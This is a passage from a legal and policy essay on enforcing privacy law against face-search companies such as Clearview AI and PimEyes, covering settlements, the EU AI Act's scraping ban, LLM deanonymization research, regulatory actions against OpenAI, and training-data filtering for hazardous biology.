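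Each time a site moves to a new company or country, a regulator has to establish which company now decides how the site uses data, find its address and deliver documents there before it can begin. If it names the wrong company, the right one can ignore the order. PimEyes moved from Poland to Dubai in under two years. The data protection authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg opened proceedings that could lead to a fine in December 2022, and had announced no result when Koever wrote about the site nearly four years later, in October 2026.

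Campaigners and private plaintiffs do not appear to have done better. Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, complained to the ICO about PimEyes in November 2022. In May 2023, five people sued in Illinois under the state's biometric privacy act, naming companies in Poland, Belize and elsewhere that they linked to PimEyes. Neither the complaint nor the lawsuit is known to have produced an order that PimEyes obeyed.

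Publicity may have achieved more. In 2022 The Intercept reported that PimEyes searches could return potentially explicit pictures of children, and in October 2023 the site began using software that estimates age to block searches for children's faces. PimEyes depends on paying customers, and bad press could lose it some of them.

Regulators probably had their best chance to act against PimEyes in Poland. Until 2020 the people who ran the site lived in the EU, where an authority could have fined them and collected the money. Under the British Columbia court's reasoning, selling the brand would not have ended a regulator's power over what they had already done. But few people had heard of the site by then, and complaints usually come after a service has become popular.

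### Customers, payments and withdrawal

When regulators can't reach a face-search company, they can act against its customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in February 2021 for using Clearview unlawfully. The police were based in Sweden, had money to pay a fine and were bound by Swedish law. Biometric Update's *Appeals Court confirms Clearview AI biometric data collection violates BC privacy law* notes that Clearview stopped serving Canada's federal police after privacy regulators began their investigation.

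Threatening a foreign company's domestic customers works well against sales, which matters to people whose own police might otherwise look them up. But it doesn't stop the company from collecting data, so an American officer can still find a Canadian in the database. The threat also works only once, because after Clearview left Canada, regulators had no Canadian customers to threaten. In Britain, Clearview used its lack of domestic clients as part of its defence.

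Clearview argued in British Columbia that the ban on selling there was unnecessary because it had already left. The court noted that its departure looked temporary and seemed to be a response to the investigation, so the ban keeps it from returning. An unpaid fine also discourages a company from doing business in a country. If a company owes €30 million in the Netherlands, any money it puts in a Dutch bank account could be seized. This deterrent may be the main effect of the European fines so far.

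Payment companies could put much more pressure on PimEyes, which sells subscriptions to the public, than on Clearview, which has government contracts. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard cut off the pornography site Pornhub after reports of child abuse material, and within days the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. No regulator appears to have used payment pressure against either face-search company. Card companies can act quickly because they don't need to prove anything in court, but this also means that a lawful but unpopular site could lose its income.

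Regulators have less leverage through hosting firms. A regulator could order a host in its own country to stop serving a face-search engine, but the engine's owner could copy the database to a host elsewhere. The move might interrupt service for a few days, a minor disruption for a company that has already changed countries twice.

Courts and agencies in a company's home country can constrain it most effectively. Clearview defended and settled the cases brought in the United States, where courts could reach its money, and it changed its service in Illinois while it was still being sued there. European authorities have no such partner in the United States, because no federal law there clearly forbids what Clearview does.

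### Who sets the rules for the web

Clearview's objection that no state should set rules for the whole web is a serious one. It told the court that if collecting data about people in British Columbia is enough to bring a company under the province's law, then that law covers any website that records the location of a visitor who is in the province. A small company would have to follow the laws of some two hundred countries, and some of those laws would conflict. Google made the same complaint in *Equustek*. The trial judge accepted that her reasoning might give every state jurisdiction over Google's search service, but she thought this a natural consequence of doing business globally.

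The British Columbia court replied that Clearview's collection was systematic, so the case had little bearing on a website with an occasional visitor. It also quoted the Supreme Court's view that when several regulators act against the same cross-border scheme, the overlap is "a feature, not a flaw". It thought the alternative would be worse for privacy, because any company that collected people's personal information through a global search engine would be immune from the laws of the places where those people lived.

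That reply is convincing about Clearview but doesn't deal with bad laws. An authoritarian government could order a foreign archive to delete photographs of its officials, and its connection to those pictures would be at least as real as British Columbia's was to Clearview's. Privacy International wants local laws to bind global companies, but it concedes that governments often regulate badly, and cites the British government's secret orders to make Apple weaken its encryption.

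Regulators can reduce the problem of enforcing orders abroad by limiting what the orders cover. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that when Google must remove a search result under European law, it does not generally have to remove it from its sites worldwide. Most of the orders against Clearview similarly cover only the residents of one country or province, though errors in sorting faces by residence would affect other people too.

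A state cannot collect its fines abroad by itself, so the authoritarian government's order to the archive has no effect unless another country helps enforce it. The same limit protects Clearview from the Dutch fine. Removing the limit for every order would therefore be a mistake, but states could agree to remove it for conduct that both of them forbid, as they usually do for extradition. An American court could then help enforce an order against a face index if American law also prohibited such an index. Illinois's law on face scans comes close, but a treaty would bind the United States as a whole, and Congress has passed no such rule.

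## Limiting who may use the capability

American courts could seize Clearview's money, and in 2022 the company agreed in the United States to give up a whole group of customers, though it kept its photographs. Such a use restriction allows a capability to exist but limits who may have it and for what purpose. Most countries treat morphine the same way, letting hospitals stock it and doctors prescribe it for pain but banning recreational sales.

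Use restrictions avoid the hardest problem with deletion orders, that of working out which faces belong to one country's residents. A court can also check a list of customers far more easily than a database of billions of pictures. Companies are more likely to agree to use restrictions than to deletion orders. Clearview argues that a deletion order could end its business, as Burt reported, but it signed the American restriction and stayed in business.

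### The ACLU settlement

The ACLU sued Clearview in May 2020 together with its Illinois branch and four other groups, including organisations for sex workers and survivors of sexual exploitation. They relied on BIPA, the Illinois act that requires consent for face scans. The two sides signed the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* on 4 May 2022, without any admission of liability. A week later Judge Meyerson made its main terms binding in the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022). The order divides Clearview's possible American customers as follows:

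| Who wants to search the database | May Clearview give access? | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Private company or individual | No, unless BIPA's consent rules or exemptions allow it | Permanently |
| Private company in Illinois | No, even if BIPA would allow it | Until May 2027 |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including police | No | Until May 2027 |
| Government employee acting privately | No | Permanently |
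| State and local agencies outside Illinois | Yes | No ban |
| Federal agencies, including their Illinois offices | Yes | No ban |

The line between private and public customers largely follows BIPA, which exempts contractors working for state and local government, so the ACLU would have struggled to win a permanent ban on those sales. *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* explains that the five-year ban stops Clearview from using this exemption in Illinois. After May 2027, the company can offer its searches to the Chicago police again unless Illinois changes its law. Until then, a federal agent in Chicago may run a search that a city detective may not. The order binds Clearview, not the agencies, so it probably doesn't stop the agent from running a search for the detective.

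Several other terms are weaker than they appear. Clearview promised to delete the facial vectors it had held while it still served private customers. But the agreement lets it compute vectors again from the same photographs while it operates under one of BIPA's exemptions, and the ACLU accepted that Clearview would do so or already had. Clearview must filter out photographs whose location data places them in Illinois, but only for five years. It paid $50,000 for online advertisements about its opt-out programme, less than half a cent per Illinois resident.

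The ban covers the database but not the matching software. Clearview announced in a press release, which Jotup reposted as *Clearview AI Settles ACLU Illinois Lawsuit*, that it could still provide its algorithm to private businesses for security purposes. A shop that complied with BIPA could therefore buy the software and search its own pictures of suspected shoplifters, but not Clearview's billions of web photographs.

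Before the lawsuits, Clearview's customers included private companies, such as the department store Macy's, that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. According to the plaintiffs in the federal class action, Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. The Seventh Circuit noted that the company has served only government agencies and their contractors since the ACLU settlement, if not earlier.

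The settlement's text describes Clearview's private sales as already ended, so the settlement did not cause that change by itself. In the same press release, the company said that its current business would not change. The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* reported that Ton-That, then chief executive, had said earlier in 2022 that Clearview would concentrate on federal agencies. The order mainly stops the company from returning to private buyers when publicity fades or money runs short. That still helps someone hiding from a violent former partner, although the partner can buy a search from PimEyes instead.

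### A class action with little cash to win

The federal class action combined eleven lawsuits on behalf of almost everyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. It included claims under BIPA for Illinois residents and under older privacy and publicity laws for residents of California, New York and Virginia. Everyone else could only claim unjust enrichment, arguing that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense, and ask for a court declaration.

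In 2022, lawyers for the class first asked for a large cash payment, but the talks failed because Clearview couldn't afford one. In 2023, both sides agreed to base a deal on the company's future value. Jon Loevy, the lead lawyer for the class, called the deal a "creative solution" to Clearview's lack of cash (Fortune, 2024).

The settlement promised the class a payment equal to the value of a 23% stake in Clearview if the company went public, merged or was sold. A retired judge, acting as settlement master, could instead sell the right to that payment. He could also demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from the date of final approval, if he did so by 30 September 2027. At Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024, the stake was worth $51.75 million.

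Each Illinois claimant would get ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois gave an estimate of 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims and approved lawyers' fees of 39.1% of the fund. Suppose 100,000 people claimed, of whom 20,000 lived in Illinois, 30,000 in the other three states and 50,000 elsewhere. Ignoring administrative costs, the fund would pay

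$51.75 million × 0.609 / 400,000 shares ≈ $79 per share

An Illinois claimant would then receive about $790 and an Ohio claimant about $79. Everyone who neither filed a claim nor opted out, which is most of the country, would give up their legal claims without payment.

Clearview accepted no new limit on its business in the settlement. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia objected in the district court, but Judge Coleman approved the deal on 20 March 2025. She reasoned that BIPA could not support a nationwide injunction and that the ACLU had already obtained most of what was available under the act. Some of the objectors continued to oppose the settlement on appeal. By then the coalition wanted an injunction, or at least a way for anyone in the country to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

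### Why the approval fell

Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. Bott (2026) reported in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal* that at the January 2026 hearing the judges pressed their lawyer to suggest a fairer deal, given the risk that Clearview would go bankrupt and pay nobody. On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on a narrower ground than the objectors' main complaint about privacy.

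The fund was fixed, so every additional share for an Illinois resident reduced what the others received. Yet each of the four people who approved the deal for the class belonged to one of the favoured state groups, and no lawyer acted only for the people who would get one share. The court accepted that the Illinois claims were stronger and did not call the 10:5:1 split unfair, but it couldn't tell how much stronger they were when nobody had bargained for the people with one share. It also saw a possible "red flag" because all eight original class representatives had refused the deal and the lead lawyers had replaced them.

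The judges otherwise found no inherent problem in paying the class with a stake in Clearview or leaving the company's business unchanged. They noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that its current practices "clearly violate". The court was deciding whether people could reasonably settle untested claims, not whether Clearview's business is lawful. It was applying American law, so the European and Canadian findings against Clearview were not relevant.

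The remark does show how much a use restriction can protect the company that accepts it. Clearview gave up private customers, which moved most of its business under BIPA's exemption for government contractors. When new privacy laws in other states required it, the company offered opt-outs or left. By March 2025, the opt-out was available in twelve states. After these changes, the class had little left to support a demand for an injunction.

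The case is now back with the district court. If the parties propose a similar deal, Judge Coleman must examine Clearview's revenue herself and consider why the original representatives refused the last one. *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a case page from Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the objectors, lists no step after the remand, and no new settlement had become public by early December 2026. The parties could fix the procedural fault by appointing separate representatives and lawyers for the nationwide group, and the ruling would then allow another settlement that does not limit face searches.

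### A liability larger than the company

If a court awarded BIPA's $1,000 minimum for negligence once to each of some 12 million Illinois residents, Clearview would owe

12,000,000 × $1,000 = $12 billion

This is about 53 times the company's estimated value. At $5,000 each, the minimum for reckless or intentional violations, the total would be $60 billion. The calculation is per person, not per scan. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit decided that Illinois's 2024 limit on repeated damages also applies to older cases, which ended "per-scan" awards in that circuit's federal courts, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

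The $12 billion is an upper limit on negligence damages, since some residents are not in the database and the Illinois Supreme Court has not settled whether judges must award the full amount. But Clearview would fail long before damages reached that total, because awards to 225,000 people, under 2% of the state, would equal its whole value. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, saw the company's accounts and attested that it could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions.

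A statute whose damages could bankrupt a company gives plaintiffs a lot of bargaining power. But they can't collect most of those damages, and a lawyer who wants compensation for clients has to keep the defendant in business. Some of the original representatives' lawyers recognized this and suggested instead settling for an injunction alone, pursuing Clearview's customers, or litigating until the company went bankrupt.

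Bankruptcy might not have ended the capability either. Andersen reported that some of Clearview's lenders held security over its technology, so they would have been paid before the class and might have sold the technology to someone else. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data went to a buyer along with the rest of the business. The ACLU agreement binds Clearview's successors, so an ordinary buyer would inherit the ban on private customers but could still sell to governments.

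### Victims with a stake in the practice

The objectors called the deal "fundamentally unfair" because the class would earn more if Clearview scanned more faces and sold more searches. They quoted Margaret Schaack, who had criticised the settlement in a law review for turning victims into shareholders. Wainer raised the same problem in *Take It at Face Value*, noting that the company's success depends on the harms the class had sued over. One class member, named Lee in the court's opinion, wrote that she wanted the company to stop, did not want a tiny fraction of its profits, and didn't care if it went bankrupt.

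The Seventh Circuit answered that the strength of this objection depended on the strength of the privacy claims, which it thought speculative. It also pointed out that uncertainty could benefit the class, because the stake would rise with Clearview's value. The objectors disliked that link between the class's stake and Clearview's value. An injured person who receives a fixed sum in instalments also needs the defendant to survive, but gains nothing if the defendant repeats the injury on a larger scale.

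Calling the class members "shareholders" slightly overstates what they would have become. They would have had a right to money, and the settlement master could inspect the books and question managers, but neither the class nor the master would have had a say in what Clearview did with the photographs. An investor with 23% of a company can usually vote. A deal that gave the class a vote, or a veto over new kinds of customer, would have met part of the objection, though it might have deterred the investors Clearview needed.

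Schaack suggested a market in which class members could sell their shares to one another, and the court found the idea intriguing. Selling would let Lee avoid profiting as Clearview grew, but buyers would still pay her according to the growth they expected, and her face would stay in the database. The conflict affects the class's lawyers more than its members, because the lawyers' share was worth about $20 million at the 2024 valuation and would have risen with it. A claimant with $79 at stake is unlikely to change her mind about surveillance.

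### Europe's ban on building the database

The EU has gone further than limiting customers. Article 5(1)(e) of its AI Act bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, stresses that this ban applies to steps taken before anyone runs a face search. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the Act's bans in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Four conditions must all hold:

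- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it;
- the system creates or expands a face-recognition database;
- it does so by untargeted scraping, meaning that it collects whatever faces it finds and does not look for particular people;
- the images come from the internet or CCTV footage.

The ban does not cover a dataset that researchers build from volunteers' photographs, as Captain Compliance's *The EU AI Act's Ban on Facial Image Scraping* notes, though the GDPR still does. Clearview's method appears to meet the last three conditions. The example of a breach in *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, is a tool that indiscriminately takes faces from social media to build a database of several billion images.

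Because the ban concerns construction, it has no general exception for companies that build databases for police forces. But it has two gaps. First, it covers systems that "create or expand" a database, so a company that stopped scraping before the ban might argue that it can go on searching what it already has. Second, the Act applies to foreign companies mainly when they sell in the EU or when someone uses their system's output there. Clearview's American clients use its results in America, so the company has a better argument that it falls outside the AI Act than that it falls outside the GDPR's rule on monitoring. PimEyes can't make that argument about the AI Act because it sells searches in Europe.

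The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but a 2026 European Commission report said that the rules for enforcing it would start only on 2 August 2026 and that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities. The Commission was reviewing whether the list of bans needed changing, and it acknowledged that its assessment was limited because there was so little experience to draw on. No authority is known to have brought a case under Article 5(1)(e).

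The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A face-search company with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €1.4 million. The Dutch authority's GDPR fine against Clearview was more than twenty times that. An order to withdraw the system is a more serious threat to a small company than the fine, but an authority would have as much trouble enforcing it abroad as any other order.

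### More faces, fewer kinds of customer

None of the American settlements asked Clearview to stop collecting, and its database kept growing. The company said in May 2022, the month of the ACLU settlement, that it held more than 20 billion faces, as Haskins reported in *Controversial facial recognition company Clearview AI banned from selling face database*. Other figures come from journalists, a court and the company's chief executive:

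| Date | Reported size | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | More than 3 billion images | Hill, in the New York Times |
| October 2021 | About 10 billion images | US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois |
| May 2022 | More than 20 billion faces | Clearview, quoted by Haskins |
| 2024 | 50 billion images | Ton-That, to Biometric Update |
| 2026 | 70 billion images or more | Biometric Update's company profile |

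No outsider appears to have audited these numbers, and Clearview has a commercial reason to make them large. They also mix counts of images with counts of faces. If they are roughly right, the company has added some 50 billion pictures since it signed the ACLU settlement, or about 30 million a day, and its remaining customers can identify many more people than they could in 2022. Restricting access doesn't limit how many pictures each search covers, and by these figures that number has more than tripled.

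Clearview's federal customers include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people. *Clearview stories* (Cushing and Masnick) listed Clearview among ICE's surveillance purchases in July 2026 and described a leaked document on the agency's tools, which included facial recognition apps. The 2022 order closed the private market to Clearview but left it free to sell to ICE, whose 2025 budget was $28.7 billion, nearly three times the previous year's, according to Techdirt's *ICE Is Going On A Surveillance Shopping Spree* (2026).

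Other agencies use Clearview for purposes that few people would oppose. The Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations, and its records show it had already been using the system for months (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). The district court cited press reports that federal investigators had used Clearview in thousands of old child exploitation cases and that public defenders had gained access to it for their clients.

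### Whether governments are the safer customers

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue that a public agency answers to courts, legislatures and voters, while almost nobody oversees a stalker or a shop's security guard. Defence lawyers can question a detective about a face match. Journalists can ask for contracts and purchasing records, which is how the bureau's early use of Clearview came to light. Even the states that opposed the class settlement told the court they did not want to stop law enforcement from using the database.

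The opposing argument is that governments can do more harm with face recognition than private buyers can. A shop that misidentifies someone can throw them out, but the police can jail them and ICE can deport them. Governments also have more reason than most private buyers to identify everyone at a protest or a place of worship. One objector to the class settlement warned that Clearview was "supercharging governments' power to surveil marginalized groups". The ACLU cites studies showing that face recognition misidentifies Black people more often than white people, which makes wrongful arrests of Black people more likely.

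Accountability also works only if people know about a search. Someone whom an officer identifies and then ignores will probably never find out. The bureau's records became public after it had started using the system, and the public learned of ICE's full list of tools through a leak. It is also unclear whether the Constitution requires a warrant for a face search. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit warned that face recognition and similar technologies would erode Americans' anonymity, but in the same ruling it allowed police to watch a house with cameras without a warrant.

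Both arguments have force because they concern different harms. Keeping the database from private buyers protects people from stalkers and employers, and the American record is fairly good evidence that Clearview has done this. The restriction does not protect people from the government. The parties drew the line between private and government customers without weighing whether agencies were safer customers than shops. They put it roughly where an Illinois statute had in 2008, before anyone had built a search engine like this one.

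The order also barely restricts how the remaining customers may use the database. A government employee must act in an official capacity, but that covers both looking for a kidnapper and identifying everyone in a crowd. The order would not stop an agency with access from using the company's experimental research tool, which Kimery (2026) described in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*.

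A legislature can restrict purposes as well as customers. Under a 2021 Maine law, police generally need probable cause to believe that an unidentified person has committed a serious crime before they request a face search. They must send the request through the FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau, and the state keeps records of requests. An investigator can therefore look for a murder suspect but can't scan the faces at a demonstration. The law doesn't bind ICE, though, because a state generally can't tell federal agencies how to do their work. Only Congress could impose the same conditions on them.

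## Controlling what frontier AI models learn from public data

Privacy law can act on a face-search engine because it uses information about people. Someone in the photographs can complain, and a regulator can order the company to delete its database. Neither works for a frontier model that has learned how viruses spread or how hackers break into computers. That knowledge usually isn't about anyone, so nobody can refuse consent to its use, and the people it might harm can't identify themselves in advance. The developer also has no index of documents to erase. Even removing a document before training may not be enough, because a model that reasons well may work out its contents, much as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment designed a bomb without secret sources.

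Lawmakers could still restrict what developers train on or what scientists publish. How well that works depends on how much a capability relies on particular data.

### Naming people from what they write

The case closest to face search is inferring personal traits from ordinary writing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that language models could infer where Reddit users lived and what they earned, among other things, from their comments. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual turn. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A careful human reader could have drawn the same inferences, but much more slowly and at much greater cost.

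Those models guessed only traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that can search the web by itself, could also identify people by name. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so someone could try 10,000 accounts for at most $40,000.

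Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are probably easier to identify than people who are trying to hide. A smaller test used genuine cases, drawn from partly redacted interviews published by Anthropic in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. The agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. The researchers judged that it got 9 right and 2 wrong, though they could not fully verify those matches.

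The researchers also built a system for searching large collections of profiles. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles, it looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they limited it to answers confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45% of the matches. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

People who write more are easier to identify. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the system linked 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, at a setting where about 90% of its answers were right.

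These results assume that everyone the system looks for is somewhere in the collection. A real attacker often won't know that. Let *π* be the share of searches for which a match exists, *t* the share of those matches that the system finds, and *e* the share of all searches that produce a wrong name. The share of its answers that are right is then

*πt* / (*πt* + *e*)

If *t* is 50% and *e* is 1%, about 98% of the answers are right when every search has a match, but only about a third are right when one search in a hundred has a match. An attacker can make fewer mistakes by accepting only very strong matches, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues calculated from one Reddit test that even if only one search in 10,000 had a match, their system could find about 9% of the matches while keeping 90% of its answers right.

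### What the law can still act on

Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised this protection for scattered rap-sheet records. Several of the legal tools tried against Clearview would not restore it for pseudonymous posters.

A deletion order only works if there is a collection of data to delete. The large experiments used one, but the agent that searched the web read pages as it needed them, and its user could discard everything except the name. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers scans of faces and hands but not what people write, and the EU's ban on untargeted scraping covers only face-recognition databases.

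Destroying models trained on Reddit posts would also leave much of the capability intact, because a model trained on other text could probably do much the same. When Lermen and colleagues had a model reason for longer, the share of LinkedIn matches it found at 99% accuracy rose from 36% to 45%. They take this as evidence that the model was not simply reproducing memorized training data, though they can't rule out that memorization helped.

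The GDPR still applies to the personal data in such a search, but much of the responsibility moves from one company with a database to each person who runs the search. A regulator can investigate an employer that unmasks its critics, but not everyone with a chatbot. The regulation also exempts purely personal activity, which a curious neighbour might try to use as a defence. Laws against stalking and harassment apply to what someone does with the name, so they usually apply after the victim has lost their anonymity.

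To make the search harder, Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit automated access and bulk downloads, and that model providers monitor for misuse. They doubt that providers can block misuse, because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which people routinely ask models to do for harmless reasons. Limits on bulk access would also affect the researchers and small companies that the Ninth Circuit wanted to protect in *hiQ*.

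### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Data protection authorities have made more progress on an earlier step, the use of scraped text to train chatbots. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April, after OpenAI offered to cooperate, and ordered the company to take various measures.

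In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, fined OpenAI €15 million. *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) reported that the regulator found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The Garante also objected to OpenAI's privacy notices, its lack of age checks, and its failure to notify the regulator of a data breach and to carry out an information campaign.

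In Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court ruled on OpenAI's challenge and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, without considering whether any of these findings was right. The court held that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, so Ireland now led cross-border cases against OpenAI.

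The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, disputes the court's reasoning and warns of an enforcement gap when AI products launch. A company could launch from abroad, wait to see which authority objects, and open an office elsewhere in the EU before that authority finishes its case. The new lead authority could still continue the case, and the court noted that other authorities keep the power to take urgent provisional measures. The Garante's emergency ban got OpenAI to cooperate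 in under two weeks, whereas its fine took a year and a half longer and was overturned.

OpenAI's position is almost the reverse of Clearview's, because a single authority leads the cases against it and can reach one of its subsidiaries. Before suspending OpenAI's €15 million fine in 2025, the Rome court was able to make the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The judgment does not decide whether the training was lawful.

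### Canada's split result

The joint Canadian investigation did cover the training itself. As with Clearview, the regulators had to establish jurisdiction over an American company. OpenAI objected that it had no office or employees in Canada before ChatGPT's release, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The regulators could cite ChatGPT's several million monthly users in the country.

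More than 99% of the data used to pre-train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from publicly accessible sources, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent to this use. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy offices disagreed because some of the information was sensitive and few people at the time would have expected a company to train a chatbot on what others had posted about them.

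The regulators agreed that OpenAI had broken the law but disagreed on whether it had fixed the problems. The federal office, which can only make recommendations, considered the matter conditionally resolved. It relied on OpenAI's new safeguards, its promises of further changes, and its retirement of the two models at issue, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. Quebec's commission considered the consent problem unresolved, as did Alberta and British Columbia, which saw no way to solve it for scraped data. All three provincial regulators still joined in recommendations and monitoring. The findings published in May 2026, after both models had been retired, include no order to withdraw ChatGPT.

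The federal office also reasoned that people's reasonable expectations have changed because the public now knows more about how companies train chatbots. That may be true, but it gives companies a reason not to wait for permission. A company that does something unexpected on a large enough scale can make people expect it, and companies that waited gain nothing for it. Clearview could make the same argument about face search, although its inappropriate purpose would still count against it in Canada.

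During the investigation, OpenAI told the regulators that it could not remove one person's information from a trained model. It offered instead to block that information from ChatGPT's answers and filter it out of future training. But OpenAI will do this only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person who asks. That may be impossible for someone with a common name, whereas Clearview can use a person's face to find the rest of their pictures.

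OpenAI now uses a tool to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data. This should reduce how much a model can repeat about people from memory. Masking would do little to prevent the searches that Lermen and colleagues tested, because the user supplies the posts and the agent finds the rest on the web. OpenAI also added web search to ChatGPT, partly so that users could check its claims about people, but this gives the model access to the public pages needed to identify someone.

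### Filtering hazardous text

Training-data filtering means removing documents before a model learns from them. OpenAI's masking tool does this for personal details. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on biological knowledge related to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on the same amount of text, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions.

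The filter checked each document against a list of technical terms. If a document contained at least two of them, the filter either removed it or passed it to a small classifier, a model trained to tell potentially hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, so the added computation is not a strong objection to it.

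The researchers tested the filtered models on public questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On a version that prevented the models from comparing multiple-choice answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. This is good evidence that a filter can keep a small model from learning a defined body of facts.

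The experiment tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to make a weapon, which also requires planning and laboratory skill. The models were also far smaller than frontier models and, by design, weren't competitive even with others of their size. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from the remaining data.

A filter also can't stop a model from using what it reads later. In another test, O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, and the models did well. A chatbot with web search can find such abstracts itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the search tool without the chatbot, so the extra help might be limited. This argument is more convincing for a question with a one-sentence answer than for a problem that requires someone to find, understand and combine many papers.

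### Could the law require a filter?

A law requiring developers to filter training data would have to specify what they must remove. A list of banned words would make compliance easy to check, but it would be crude. In the final stage of training, the word list alone caught 9.36% of documents, but the classifier flagged only 4.96% for removal, so nearly half of what the list caught was acceptable by the classifier's standard. A rule that banned "hazardous" documents would be less crude, but each developer would have to guess what "hazardous" meant.

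The law could instead set a maximum score on a test of hazardous knowledge, but the test would have to be designed carefully. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A developer could fail such a test because its model was good at guessing, or pass because it had trained the model to give wrong answers.

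A regulator would also need to see the training data or test the model. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had said they filtered harmful material, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A duty to disclose this information to a regulator would be easier to write than a duty to filter well. In the United States, it would also be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than an order to leave out particular scientific papers.

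The harm to defensive research is harder to judge from this experiment. When the researchers checked whether the filtered models still knew ordinary biology, they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous material. The good scores are therefore little evidence of what a vaccine researcher would lose. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its model on its own servers could keep hazardous reference material in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. That would preserve some defensive work, but the company would have to decide whom to trust.

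Filtering works less well for computer security. Security researchers publish software flaws so that others can fix them, but attackers can read the same notices. Much of the skill of breaking into software comes from reading and writing code well. A filter that removed enough programming knowledge to prevent attacks would ruin the model for programmers, including those who defend computer systems.

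### Leaving viruses out of biological models

The category of data to exclude is simpler for models trained on genetic sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the chemical "letters" of genomes. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. NVIDIA, a co-developer, lists the exclusion among the model's safety features.

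The exclusion seems to have worked as intended. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how well human viruses would function. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, another biological model, also noticeably reduced its performance on tasks about viruses.

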